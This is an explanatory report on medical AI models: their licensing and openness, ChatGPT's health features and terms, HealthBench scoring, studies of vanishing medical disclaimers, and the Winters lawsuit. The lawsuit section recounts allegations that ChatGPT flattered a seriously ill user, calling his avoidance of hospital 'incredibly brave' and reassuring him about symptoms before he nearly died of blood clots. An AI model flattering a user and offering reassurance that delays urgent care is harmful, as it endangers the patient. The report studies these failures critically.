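Alkaeed and colleagues compared 45 models from a search covering 2019 to September 2026. Most are medical or biological, and five are general-purpose models that developers adapt for health care. For each model, they recorded whether people could get the weights, whether access was gated, which licence applied, and whether the developer had released the training code and data, in full or in part. If the code and the weights had different licences, they used the one on the weights, because it determines what people may do with the model. They then checked each model against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

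Sixteen of the 45 models had an open-source licence, and 19 were gated. Only 15 had an open-source licence and no gate, so two-thirds of these "open" medical models were not free to use without conditions. None clearly met the full definition. HuatuoGPT-II came closest. Its developers published weights, code and training data, but the models it is built on have separate terms. MeditronFO, which isn't on the list, might have come closer.

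A model's licence and its access form can also impose different conditions. Prov-GigaPath, another model for tissue images, has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its access form limits users to research. Four of its competitors, including CONCH, have licences that forbid sharing modified versions. A hospital that adapts one of them to its own microscope slides can't share the improved model with another hospital, although such adaptation is one of the main reasons to release a medical model.

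Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues made a smaller yes-or-no comparison. They checked whether each model's base was fully open and whether its developer had released the medical training data, the process for preparing the data, and the training code. They recorded the licence separately. Of nine earlier downloadable medical models, four came with their medical data and two with their training code. None came with the data preparation process or had a fully open base. The MeditronFO models built on open bases met all the criteria, which is unsurprising because their developers chose them.

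The two comparisons differ on the original Meditron. Alkaeed and colleagues list its training code as released and its data as partly released, while Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, who work at the university that made it, mark both as missing. A yes-or-no scale may explain the mark for data, because it can't record a partial release, but it doesn't explain the mark for code. A buyer who needs to know what a model includes should check the files rather than rely on either table.

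### The safeguards question at NeurIPS

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, fill in a checklist that appears with the paper. The "Safeguards" question asks whether the paper describes measures for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify their answer. In its guidelines, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters. It acknowledges that many papers don't need safeguards and asks authors to "make a best faith effort".

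According to the guidelines, "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks. The developers of a medical model could choose that answer in good faith, because the question is about misuse, and a model that misses a tumour while a doctor uses it as intended has not been misused. The checklist covers that kind of harm under a separate question on broader impacts, where authors should consider what happens when a technology gives incorrect results in its intended use. The safeguards answer alone is therefore a poor guide to how seriously a team has taken the medical risks.

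CELM's developers answered yes, citing their decision to release only code, their plan for gated access and a model card that describes known failures. These measures mostly protect the patients whose records were used in training, although the model card also helps future users.

Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) also answered yes in *MedVista3D*, which describes a model for detecting disease in CT scans. They promised to release the weights under a research licence with "prohibitions on clinical deployment without regulatory approval". Such a licence would be stronger than a warning in a model card, but they had only promised it, and they did not say how they would detect a breach. One version of MedVista3D contains a Llama 3.1 model, so anyone who received that version would also have to comply with Meta's terms.

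### Two early decisions: Galactica and Med-PaLM

In November 2022, Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Meta suggested using it to summarise research and write encyclopaedia-style articles, and the site warned that the model could make things up. Users soon posted examples of authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of which they had deliberately provoked, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days. This removed the easiest way for the public to use the model, but the weights remained available to researchers, and anyone with the skill and hardware to run it could continue to do so.

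Google was more cautious with Med-PaLM, a medical model it presented the following month. Its researchers withheld the weights, citing the safety implications of unmonitored medical use. In April 2023, Google offered the successor, Med-PaLM 2, to a select group of cloud customers for limited testing. Two years later, it released MedGemma for download, relying on a licence and developers' own testing to address the risk of unmonitored use.

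### Do warnings change what downloaders do?

There is little direct evidence of whether users follow these licences and warnings, and most of it is researchers' accounts of their own conduct. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 downloadable models, including Meditron-7B, OpenBioLLM-8B and MedGemma 27B. He reports that he accepted the terms or requested access wherever a model required it, and that he complied with the licences and usage policies. But his study measured how models process written medical claims and involved no patients, so the warnings against clinical use didn't require him to change anything.

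Researchers also have a reason to be careful that start-ups and curious patients don't. NeurIPS asks authors in a checklist whether they have named and respected the licences of the models they used, and a careless answer could embarrass them in front of reviewers. But the Apache label on MedReason suggests that even researchers can lose track of licence terms when they build on another team's model.

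Developers can't easily find out more about how people use downloaded models, but researchers could survey people who download medical models, or find health apps that name the model they use and compare each app's purpose with the model card. Either would be more informative than download counts, which don't distinguish people who followed the warning from those who read it and ignored it or never saw it.

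The last group may be large for models that run on phones. Vitabile and colleagues ran both MedPsy models entirely on a OnePlus 13 phone. They warn that the models can be confidently wrong and that nobody should use them for autonomous diagnosis or treatment. Customers of a symptom app built on MedPsy would see that warning only if the company behind the app repeated it.

A warning is probably more useful when it describes a particular failure. In CELM's model card, Pradeepkumar and colleagues explain that the model often classifies mildly abnormal recordings as normal, that it needs the recording channels in a fixed order, and that it doesn't support recordings longer than about three hours. A hospital that tested CELM could have a neurologist check every "normal" result and reject recordings that are too long. A general warning such as "Not for clinical use" doesn't help a hospital choose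 precautions like these once it has decided to try a model.

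## ChatGPT's health features and the term that excludes diagnosis and treatment

Unlike the publisher of a downloadable medical model, OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, and it knows that hundreds of millions of users ask about their health every week. In 2026 it built a product for these users that can draw on their medical records, but it kept a contract term that excludes diagnosis and treatment.

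### From health questions to a health product

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness services, including Apple Health, the lab-testing company Function and the diet app MyFitnessPal. Only records from US providers could be connected. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggests using it to summarise blood tests before an appointment, plan a diet and compare insurance options based on the care a person has needed before. Users could also turn a meal plan into a grocery order. OpenAI first offered the feature to a small group from a waiting list and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

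The next change reached far more people. In May, OpenAI gave free users a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which they could ask about symptoms without joining a waiting list or connecting a record. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published on June 18, the model roughly matches the company's slower "Thinking" models on its hardest health tests. OpenAI also reports that it is better than earlier free models at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing information.

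On July 23, OpenAI opened the record-reading feature, now named Health in ChatGPT, to logged-in US users aged 18 and over, on free and paid plans. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the sources they can connect: Apple Health, records from US hospital systems, the primary care company One Medical, and Function. The hospital connections cover systems that use Epic or Oracle Health record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The feature started on the web and iPhones. It later expanded to other devices, according to a November headline, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

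Between January and July, OpenAI reversed its decision to keep ChatGPT's health area separate from other chats. It had originally promised that health information would "never flow back" into them. But among the people who had access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the health area. Someone planning dinner, for example, might want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy without first moving to another screen. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected information in any conversation if the user permits it. It asks each time by default, but users can turn off the prompts by choosing to always allow access.

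OpenAI also changed its promise about training. In January, it said it would not train its foundation models on any conversation held in the health area. It now excludes connected records, Apple Health data and the conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings, and it doesn't use any of these to target advertising. Other conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting. If a woman connects her hospital record and asks about a blood test, the conversation is automatically excluded from training. If she types in the same results by hand, whether OpenAI may train on them depends on her settings. People who avoid connecting their records to protect their privacy may not expect this.

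Users can disconnect a source at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days. Details that ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stay there until the user deletes the conversation. ChatGPT can also form "memories" from health conversations, but not directly from the records, and use them to personalise later chats. Users can turn memory off.

US law gives this data less protection than many patients probably assume. HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical records, binds hospitals and insurers but generally not consumer apps. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not describe the product as HIPAA compliant. Consumer-protection and state privacy laws may still apply, but the specific safeguards are voluntary promises by OpenAI, according to the US law firm Epstein Becker Green. Courts could also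 order OpenAI to hand over the data.

### What people ask about

In January, OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, based on an analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. It repeated that figure in June and raised it to more than 300 million in July. The category is broad and includes both people who want a running plan and people with chest pain.

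OpenAI also mentions billions of health messages a week. Even two billion would be almost nine for each of the 230 million people it counted at the time, which suggests many of them hold conversations rather than look up single facts.

OpenAI says these people want help understanding laboratory results and what a doctor said, preparing for appointments, dealing with insurance and building healthier habits. Fierce Healthcare's list of common chatbot uses includes checking symptoms, researching conditions and understanding treatments and bills. OpenAI's list is weak evidence of what people ask most often, because it comes from product announcements and doesn't give each topic's share. The uses it lists are also those that fit most easily within OpenAI's terms. The company clearly knows that people ask about symptoms, because it tests whether ChatGPT sends them to emergency care when it should.

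### What the terms exclude

OpenAI's service terms, updated on November 13, 2026, contain two sentences on medical use. OpenAI first says that its services are not intended for "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition," then makes users responsible for obeying the law when they use the services in a medical setting. Neither sentence forbids a patient from asking ChatGPT what is causing his headaches, but if he acts on a wrong answer, OpenAI can reply that it never offered a diagnosis.

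According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, such a statement helps a company separate general health information, which anyone may provide, from the practice of medicine, which requires a licence. It also leaves the user to judge whether an answer is right. A doctor has professional duties to a patient and can be sued for malpractice, but the firm thinks only the contract governs the relationship between a chatbot company and its user.

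Explanation is difficult to keep separate from diagnosis in an actual conversation. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a way to compare a new test result with earlier ones and to think through treatment options that a doctor has raised. Suppose a user's records show a kidney measurement getting worse over three tests, and the user asks what the change means. ChatGPT can hardly give a useful explanation without naming the diseases that cause such a change, and it can use the user's age, medicines and other results to narrow them down. OpenAI may call this helping the user understand a lab result, but the user may well believe they have received a diagnosis.

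The exclusion also applies to ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals. According to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the product now includes agents that operate healthcare software. In the same service terms, OpenAI tells the product's users not to rely "primarily or solely" on its output when they make decisions about a patient. OpenAI evidently expects the output to play some part in those decisions, many of which will be about treatment.

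Anthropic has similar terms for consumers. It announced Claude for Healthcare on January 11, 2026, four days after ChatGPT Health. According to Epstein Becker Green, subscribers can connect laboratory results, health records and data from wearable devices to Claude through services such as HealthEx, Apple Health and Android Health Connect. Anthropic says that it doesn't train its models on this data and that users control what they share. Like OpenAI, it disclaims liability for the accuracy of health answers, states that the consumer product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and refers people to health professionals for personal guidance. A patient who got a wrong answer would therefore face much the same contractual obstacles with either company.

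### How the usage policy changed

Mondaq's *OpenAI's ChatGPT API* (2024), a guide for developers of health software, describes a ban in OpenAI's usage policy on telling people whether they have a health condition and on giving them instructions for treating one. OpenAI also told developers not to use its models to triage or manage life-threatening problems. Its stated reason was that it had not fine-tuned the models to provide medical information. That reason no longer holds, since OpenAI now describes "dedicated training" for health conversations.

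The guide appeared on January 18, 2024, eight days after OpenAI revised the policy, so it probably describes the older text. According to CTV News, by January 2025 the policy banned providing tailored advice that could significantly affect the safety, well-being or rights of others. The table compares four versions of the rule.

| Version | What it ruled out | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Described in January 2024 | "Telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition"; instructions for treating one | Mainly developers who built on the models |
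| January 2025 | "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" that could significantly affect others | People who used the models to advise others |
| October 2025 | "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Unclear |
| November 2026 | "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | People who build or offer tools |

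In October 2025, OpenAI merged the rules for all its products into a single list of what people "cannot use our services for". One item is the "provision" of tailored advice, but it doesn't specify who provides the advice or to whom. A nurse who copies ChatGPT's answers into messages to patients is clearly providing advice. But a patient who asks ChatGPT for advice could also be using it to provide advice to themselves, and on that reading the rule banned one of the most common uses of ChatGPT.

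Many people read it that way and also assumed that ChatGPT would now refuse to answer. Black Dot Research's *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?* (2025) traces the claim to a post on X with more than 2.4 million views. The post left some readers panicking about losing the tool and others pleased. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers also celebrated a ban "prematurely and inaccurately". It found that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request.

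OpenAI denied that anything had changed, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that the company's change log listed no recent change to how sensitive topics are handled. OpenAI was right that the model had not changed and that the basic rule was not new. But the new wording was broader than the old, and readers could reasonably take it literally.

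OpenAI probably wrote the term excluding diagnosis and treatment as one short rule for too many products, but some still read it literally. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who is suing OpenAI over medical advice, describes the October revision as a fundamental shift that prohibited users from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. If that were correct, OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT Health just ten weeks after prohibiting much of what people would use it for.

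The current version, which took effect on November 20, 2026, is much clearer. OpenAI now directs the rule at people who build or offer tools for others, and adds that nobody may state or imply that the AI itself has professional credentials. It has also broadened a separate rule on automation, which required human review of high-stakes medical "decisions" in the October 2025 version and now covers "actions", including submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's safety or access to services. A company would probably break this rule if it let ChatGPT file patients' insurance appeals without human review.

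### What OpenAI does to make the answers safer

OpenAI relies mainly on training and testing rather than on refusals. More than 260 physicians, who between them have practised in 60 countries, review example answers and describe what a good one would contain. OpenAI uses their comments to train its models and to write tests for them. By June 2026 the physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers. Physicians also tested Health in ChatGPT with connected records before its release, and separate teams tried to make it leak health data through other connected services. If a user asks ChatGPT to send a training plan to a running partner, for example, additional checks are supposed to confirm that it shares only what the user requested.

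In one experiment, OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with answers from several models, in 3,500 reviews. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. The experiment tested how well physicians write answers to strangers, which is a small part of their work. In a clinic, they can also examine the patient, order a test and notice that someone looks ill.

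OpenAI also runs automated monitors that look for possible factual errors in real health conversations. In June it reported that the share of answers with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. A 71% drop could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and at ChatGPT's scale the difference would be millions of answers a week. The figure also leaves out any errors the monitors cannot detect.

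Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president for health products, told reporters in July that the latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when a person needs it, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare quotes both figures, which come from OpenAI's own tests. In an independent study cited in the Winters complaint, however, ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies.

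Even if OpenAI's figures are right, the remaining errors affect many people. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 300 million people who ask each week describes an emergency, though the true proportion may be quite different. With an error rate just under 1%, ChatGPT would fail to send almost 3,000 of those 300,000 people to emergency care, and it would send about 3 million others there needlessly.

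This safeguard also requires ChatGPT to do something very close to the diagnosis that the service terms exclude. To decide whether a user should call an ambulance, ChatGPT has to judge what might be wrong and how serious it is. This is triage, which takes much of the same reasoning as diagnosis.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's best-known health test is HealthBench, which it published in 2025. It uses realistic conversations, whereas earlier tests mostly used multiple-choice exam questions. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging the next answer. Each criterion carries points, and criteria that describe mistakes carry negative points. An AI model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points divided by the highest total possible.

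One example is the man with tightness in his chest who asks a chatbot whether he can wait until morning. The rubric below is invented, but it works like a real one.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the tightness could come from his heart | +5 | Yes | No |
| Advises him not to drive himself | +3 | Yes | No |
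| Names other warning signs, such as sweating | +2 | Yes | No |
| Adds that he can wait until morning if the pain stays mild | −9 | Yes | No |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | 11 (55%) | 10 (50%) |

The long answer scores higher, even though it contains a sentence that could lead to the man's death. If he is frightened and would rather not go to hospital, he may remember only the part about waiting. The short answer leaves out useful information but gives him no excuse to delay. The physicians could change the ranking by setting a larger penalty, so it depends on how serious they judge each fault to be. A high average score can also hide a few dangerous answers among many thorough ones.

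Critics can misread the scores too. Winters's lawyers write that a newer model "didn't clear a 70% success rate" on realistic conversations in August 2025. They probably mean HealthBench, where the score is the share of available points a model earns, not the share of conversations in which it succeeds. Many of the points the model missed may have been for leaving out helpful details.

In OpenAI's more recent results, every model in the GPT-5.6 family, released by July 2026, outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench. The company calls GPT-5.6 Sol, available to paying users, its strongest model yet for health. Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant at the July launch, so the people least able to afford a doctor were probably using the weaker model.

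All of these results are limited by the fact that OpenAI wrote the test. It recruited the physicians and chose what to measure and how to score it. It also trains its models on feedback from the same network of physicians, so a rising score may partly reflect the models learning these reviewers' preferences. OpenAI published HealthBench openly, so other researchers can run it and criticise the rubrics. But even with a perfect rubric, the test would measure only the text of an answer, not what the reader does next.

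### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, the day before OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT. The complaint gives his account and includes many quotations from his conversations. Its claims have not been tested at trial.

Winters began using ChatGPT with GPT-4o in June 2024, mostly for practical matters and Bible study. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that several doctors had dismissed his symptoms. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT's answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked whether his prostate test result was typical of a type of prostatitis. ChatGPT answered that the result was not typically expected and offered to help develop a treatment plan. His lawyers treat this exchange as a step towards ChatGPT practising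 medicine, but explaining a test result is among the first uses OpenAI mentions when it promotes its health features.

In June 2025 Winters had several severe dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. He spent most of the following weeks in a recliner. According to the complaint, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him that resting in the recliner was right. On June 10 he was too dizzy to stand. He photographed the distance from the floor to his chair, and ChatGPT explained how to scoot back to it but did not urge him to get medical help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

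Hours before his collapse, he mentioned tenderness in his groin to ChatGPT, which described it as probably a minor part of his existing condition and "not something dangerous". On July 13, blood clots blocked arteries in both his lungs (pulmonary embolism), and he nearly died. His doctors concluded that lack of movement had caused the clots, and one rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia.

The facts in the complaint leave the cause of Winters's illness open to dispute. His doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused his dizziness at home. If they caused his first dizzy spells, they formed before he took to the recliner, so ChatGPT's advice to rest can't have produced them. That would weaken the claim that the advice made him ill but strengthen the claim that it delayed his treatment. OpenAI could also point out that emergency staff examined him after the sermon and found him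 stable, and that his wife, a registered nurse, and members of his church were there to advise him. His lawyers answer that ChatGPT's replies encouraged him to trust it over them.

The statement about intended use may not protect OpenAI much. Winters's lawyers rely on California's product liability law, under which a product must be reasonably safe when people use it in an intended "or reasonably foreseeable manner". OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee people asking ChatGPT about their symptoms, because it publishes the number who do. The lawyers also accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence, failing to warn users and designing GPT-4o to flatter them. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that an update had made the model overly supportive, which gives the last accusation some support.

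Winters is seeking damages and court orders that would require ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and to refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. They would also require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, and to pause its consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors found them safe.

The audit is the most sensible of these requests, since nearly all the favourable evidence comes from OpenAI. A blanket refusal would stop ChatGPT from telling people that their symptoms need urgent attention, which Winters says it failed to do for him. Automatic termination has a similar problem, since the software would have to tell the user to call for help before ending the conversation. His lawyers note that OpenAI already blocks requests for things like song lyrics, but software can recognise those requests far more easily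 than a blood clot that a user describes as a twinge.

When a reporter asked Alexander about the case, she said it was too simple to treat chatbots "as the whole story" behind people's medical decisions. She stressed that many people lack timely access to good care and that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Her figures on emergency referrals were for the latest models, so they do not show how GPT-4o would have performed when Winters used it a year earlier.

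According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the family in an earlier case blames ChatGPT's advice on drugs for the overdose of a young man named Sam. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version it no longer offers. Replacing that version may protect future users, but it leaves open who should pay for any harm it caused. In another suit, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

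The Winters case is in San Francisco County Superior Court, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The pause Winters requested had not taken effect by November 2026, when OpenAI extended its health features to more devices.

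## The disappearance of medical disclaimers from chatbot answers

Few people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have read the terms of use that exclude diagnosis and treatment. Many chatbot answers used to include a similar warning, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice", but most newer models rarely give one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured the change across models that five developers released between 2022 and 2025.

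### The study

Sharma and colleagues gave the models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays, 500 skin images and 500 medical questions. Half the X-rays showed pneumonia, half the skin images showed malignant conditions, and the mammograms ranged from normal to highly suspicious. They asked a simple question about each image, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They took the medical questions from popular internet searches, 100 on each of five subjects.

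The researchers submitted every input three times to each model through its API between February and April 2025. The years in their results are therefore the models' release years, and the "2022" answers come from an old model queried in 2025.

The researchers then searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI" and reviewed answers by hand. They did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it does not describe the model's limits. The table shows the percentage of answers with a disclaimer for four of the developers.

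| Developer | Earlier model, text questions | 2025 model, text questions | 2025 model, images (mammograms / chest X-rays / skin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 26.3 | GPT-4.5: 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| xAI | Grok Beta: 6 | Grok 3: 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 57.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1 | 26.9 / 68.8 / 26.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 7.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8 | 0 / 0 / 3.1 |

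For text questions, the average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 figure. If the 2024 average weights its nine models equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%. Disclaimers had therefore nearly disappeared from those models' answers by 2024, a year earlier than the averages suggest.

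For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% doesn't match their results for individual 2025 models, which have a simple average of 10.4%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure, so the 1.05% may have a misplaced decimal point. If so, the rate for images fell by about half, and nearly all the remaining disclaimers came from Google's model.

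Across all the language models, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were rarer in answers about test results (5.2%), emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety and interactions (2.5%). This is odd, since a wrong answer about an emergency or a drug interaction can cause harm within hours. The pattern for images made more sense, because models gave disclaimers more often when the image showed something serious. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave one for 34% of all mammograms but for 52% of the most suspicious ones.

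### Advice to see a doctor

Sharma and colleagues would record an answer that tells a man with tightness in his chest to "call an ambulance now" as having no disclaimer, even though it gives him the most useful warning possible.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both disclaimers and referrals. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 queries that real patients had sent to online doctors, and graded each answer by the strongest warning in it. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient to consult a professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in Sharma's test, plainly told patients to see a doctor in 89% of its answers. The models also responded to urgency, and all but four of the 160 answers to the most urgent queries plainly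 told the patient to get medical help.

The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Reis and colleagues kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who wanted advice, which are the most likely to prompt a referral. Many of Sharma's questions were about drugs or test results.

But results vary widely even when researchers look for the same kind of sentence. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1 to 2% for OpenAI's late-2024 models on other medical images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten chatbots on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. The test date may matter too. In *Comparing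 AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, warnings and refusals clustered on particular dates, apparently because companies had changed their software.

Sharma's use of the API is another limitation, because most patients use an app. An API test misses the app's own instructions and any fixed notice beside the chat. The researchers acknowledge that the API and the app may differ and recommend comparing them. Users may still overlook a notice on the screen. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticises how Google presents warnings with the AI summaries above its search results.

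### Models from 2026

The largest recent measurement covers only mental health. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, someone describing a loved one, and a person describing their own symptoms. They sent five questions about each version to 41 models through their APIs, and an AI judge checked the 35,055 answers for warnings. The judge agreed with human coders 92% of the time on whether an answer contained a disclaimer.

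The judge found a disclaimer in 11% of answers and advice to consult a professional in 85%. Patients and relatives got a disclaimer more often than clinicians did (14% compared with 6%). The table gives percentages for the version in which people describe their own symptoms.

| Developer | Oldest model tested: disclaimer | Newest model tested: disclaimer | Newest model tested: advises a professional |
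|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | 100 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2 | Claude Fable 5: 2 | 99 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1 | 93 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56 | Grok 4.6: 40 | 100 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: 2 | Mistral Medium 3.5: 1 | 76 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B: 8 | Qwen 3.8 Max: 4 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 24 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 28 | 99 |
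| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 27 | Kimi K3: 1 | 95 |

Flathers and colleagues see no clear pattern in disclaimer use across model families or generations. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still almost never give them. xAI's Grok 3 gave none in Sharma's test, but disclaimers later returned in xAI's models and then became somewhat less common again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them often, but the newest Google model in the audit almost never does.

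The 11% average does not show a general recovery from Sharma's 0.97%, because the two teams asked different questions and counted disclaimers differently. Both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma's mental health questions but in no more than 24% of its answers to any of Flathers's three versions. It is risky to combine the two studies into a single trend when their results for the same model differ this much.

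Developers' descriptions can also be hard to match with the measurements. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. In Flathers's audit, none of the nine Claude models acknowledged these limits in more than 5% of answers to patients, although they recommended a professional in 86 to 99%. Anthropic may count these recommendations as acknowledging limits, or Claude may behave differently in the app and on other medical subjects.

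### Why disclaimers declined

Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause because they had no access to the developers' training methods. They found that models which interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The link was strongest for mammograms and was not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images when analysed separately. Newer models tend to be more accurate, so other changes that developers made over the same period could also explain the correlation. The researchers did not report this comparison for text questions.

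OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o are a better clue. On mammograms, the May 2024 version gave disclaimers in 11.7% of answers, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. This suggests that OpenAI changed something in the model's later training, although not necessarily on purpose.

Training models to be helpful is a plausible cause. Developers reward answers that people or automated graders prefer, and graders may regard disclaimers as clutter. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, scores "disclaimer density" on a scale that ends at "disclaimer-saturated", and its scoring guide calls disclaimers "liability hedging". *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, awards points for disclaimers. But removing those points raised no model's score by more than 0.039 and left the ranking unchanged, so a developer would lose few points by leaving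 disclaimers out. Neither test shows how any company trained its models.

Companies may also have dropped disclaimers to compete for users. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in Sharma's study, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so use chatbots more. This is an informed opinion about the companies' motives.

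The evidence that disclaimers annoy users is mixed. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes an experiment with voice assistants in which some participants called the disclaimer redundant or confusing. But when asked which assistant they would choose for another conversation about medicines, 17 of the 32 participants picked one that gave a disclaimer.

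### Do people act on them?

The same experiment provides the best evidence that a disclaimer can change what people intend to do. Each participant read four scripted questions aloud to simulated assistants, which always gave harmful advice. In one script, a person taking a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers. Half the answers ended by saying that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

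After hearing the disclaimer, participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases, compared with 4 of 64 without it. This is a large effect for one sentence, though in most cases participants who heard it still didn't plan to contact one. Across all conversations, participants chose to follow the harmful advice 42% of the time. The experiment was small, used speech rather than text, and recorded intentions, not actions.

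In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got less clear results from 115 people who read 15 short chatbot exchanges. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to just under 90% for those without. The exchanges also differed in accuracy, tone and medical problem, and everyone read them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers. It does show that some protection is necessary, because although participants trusted inaccurate advice less, more than a third thought that one inaccurate answer, about a headache with visual disturbance, was accurate.

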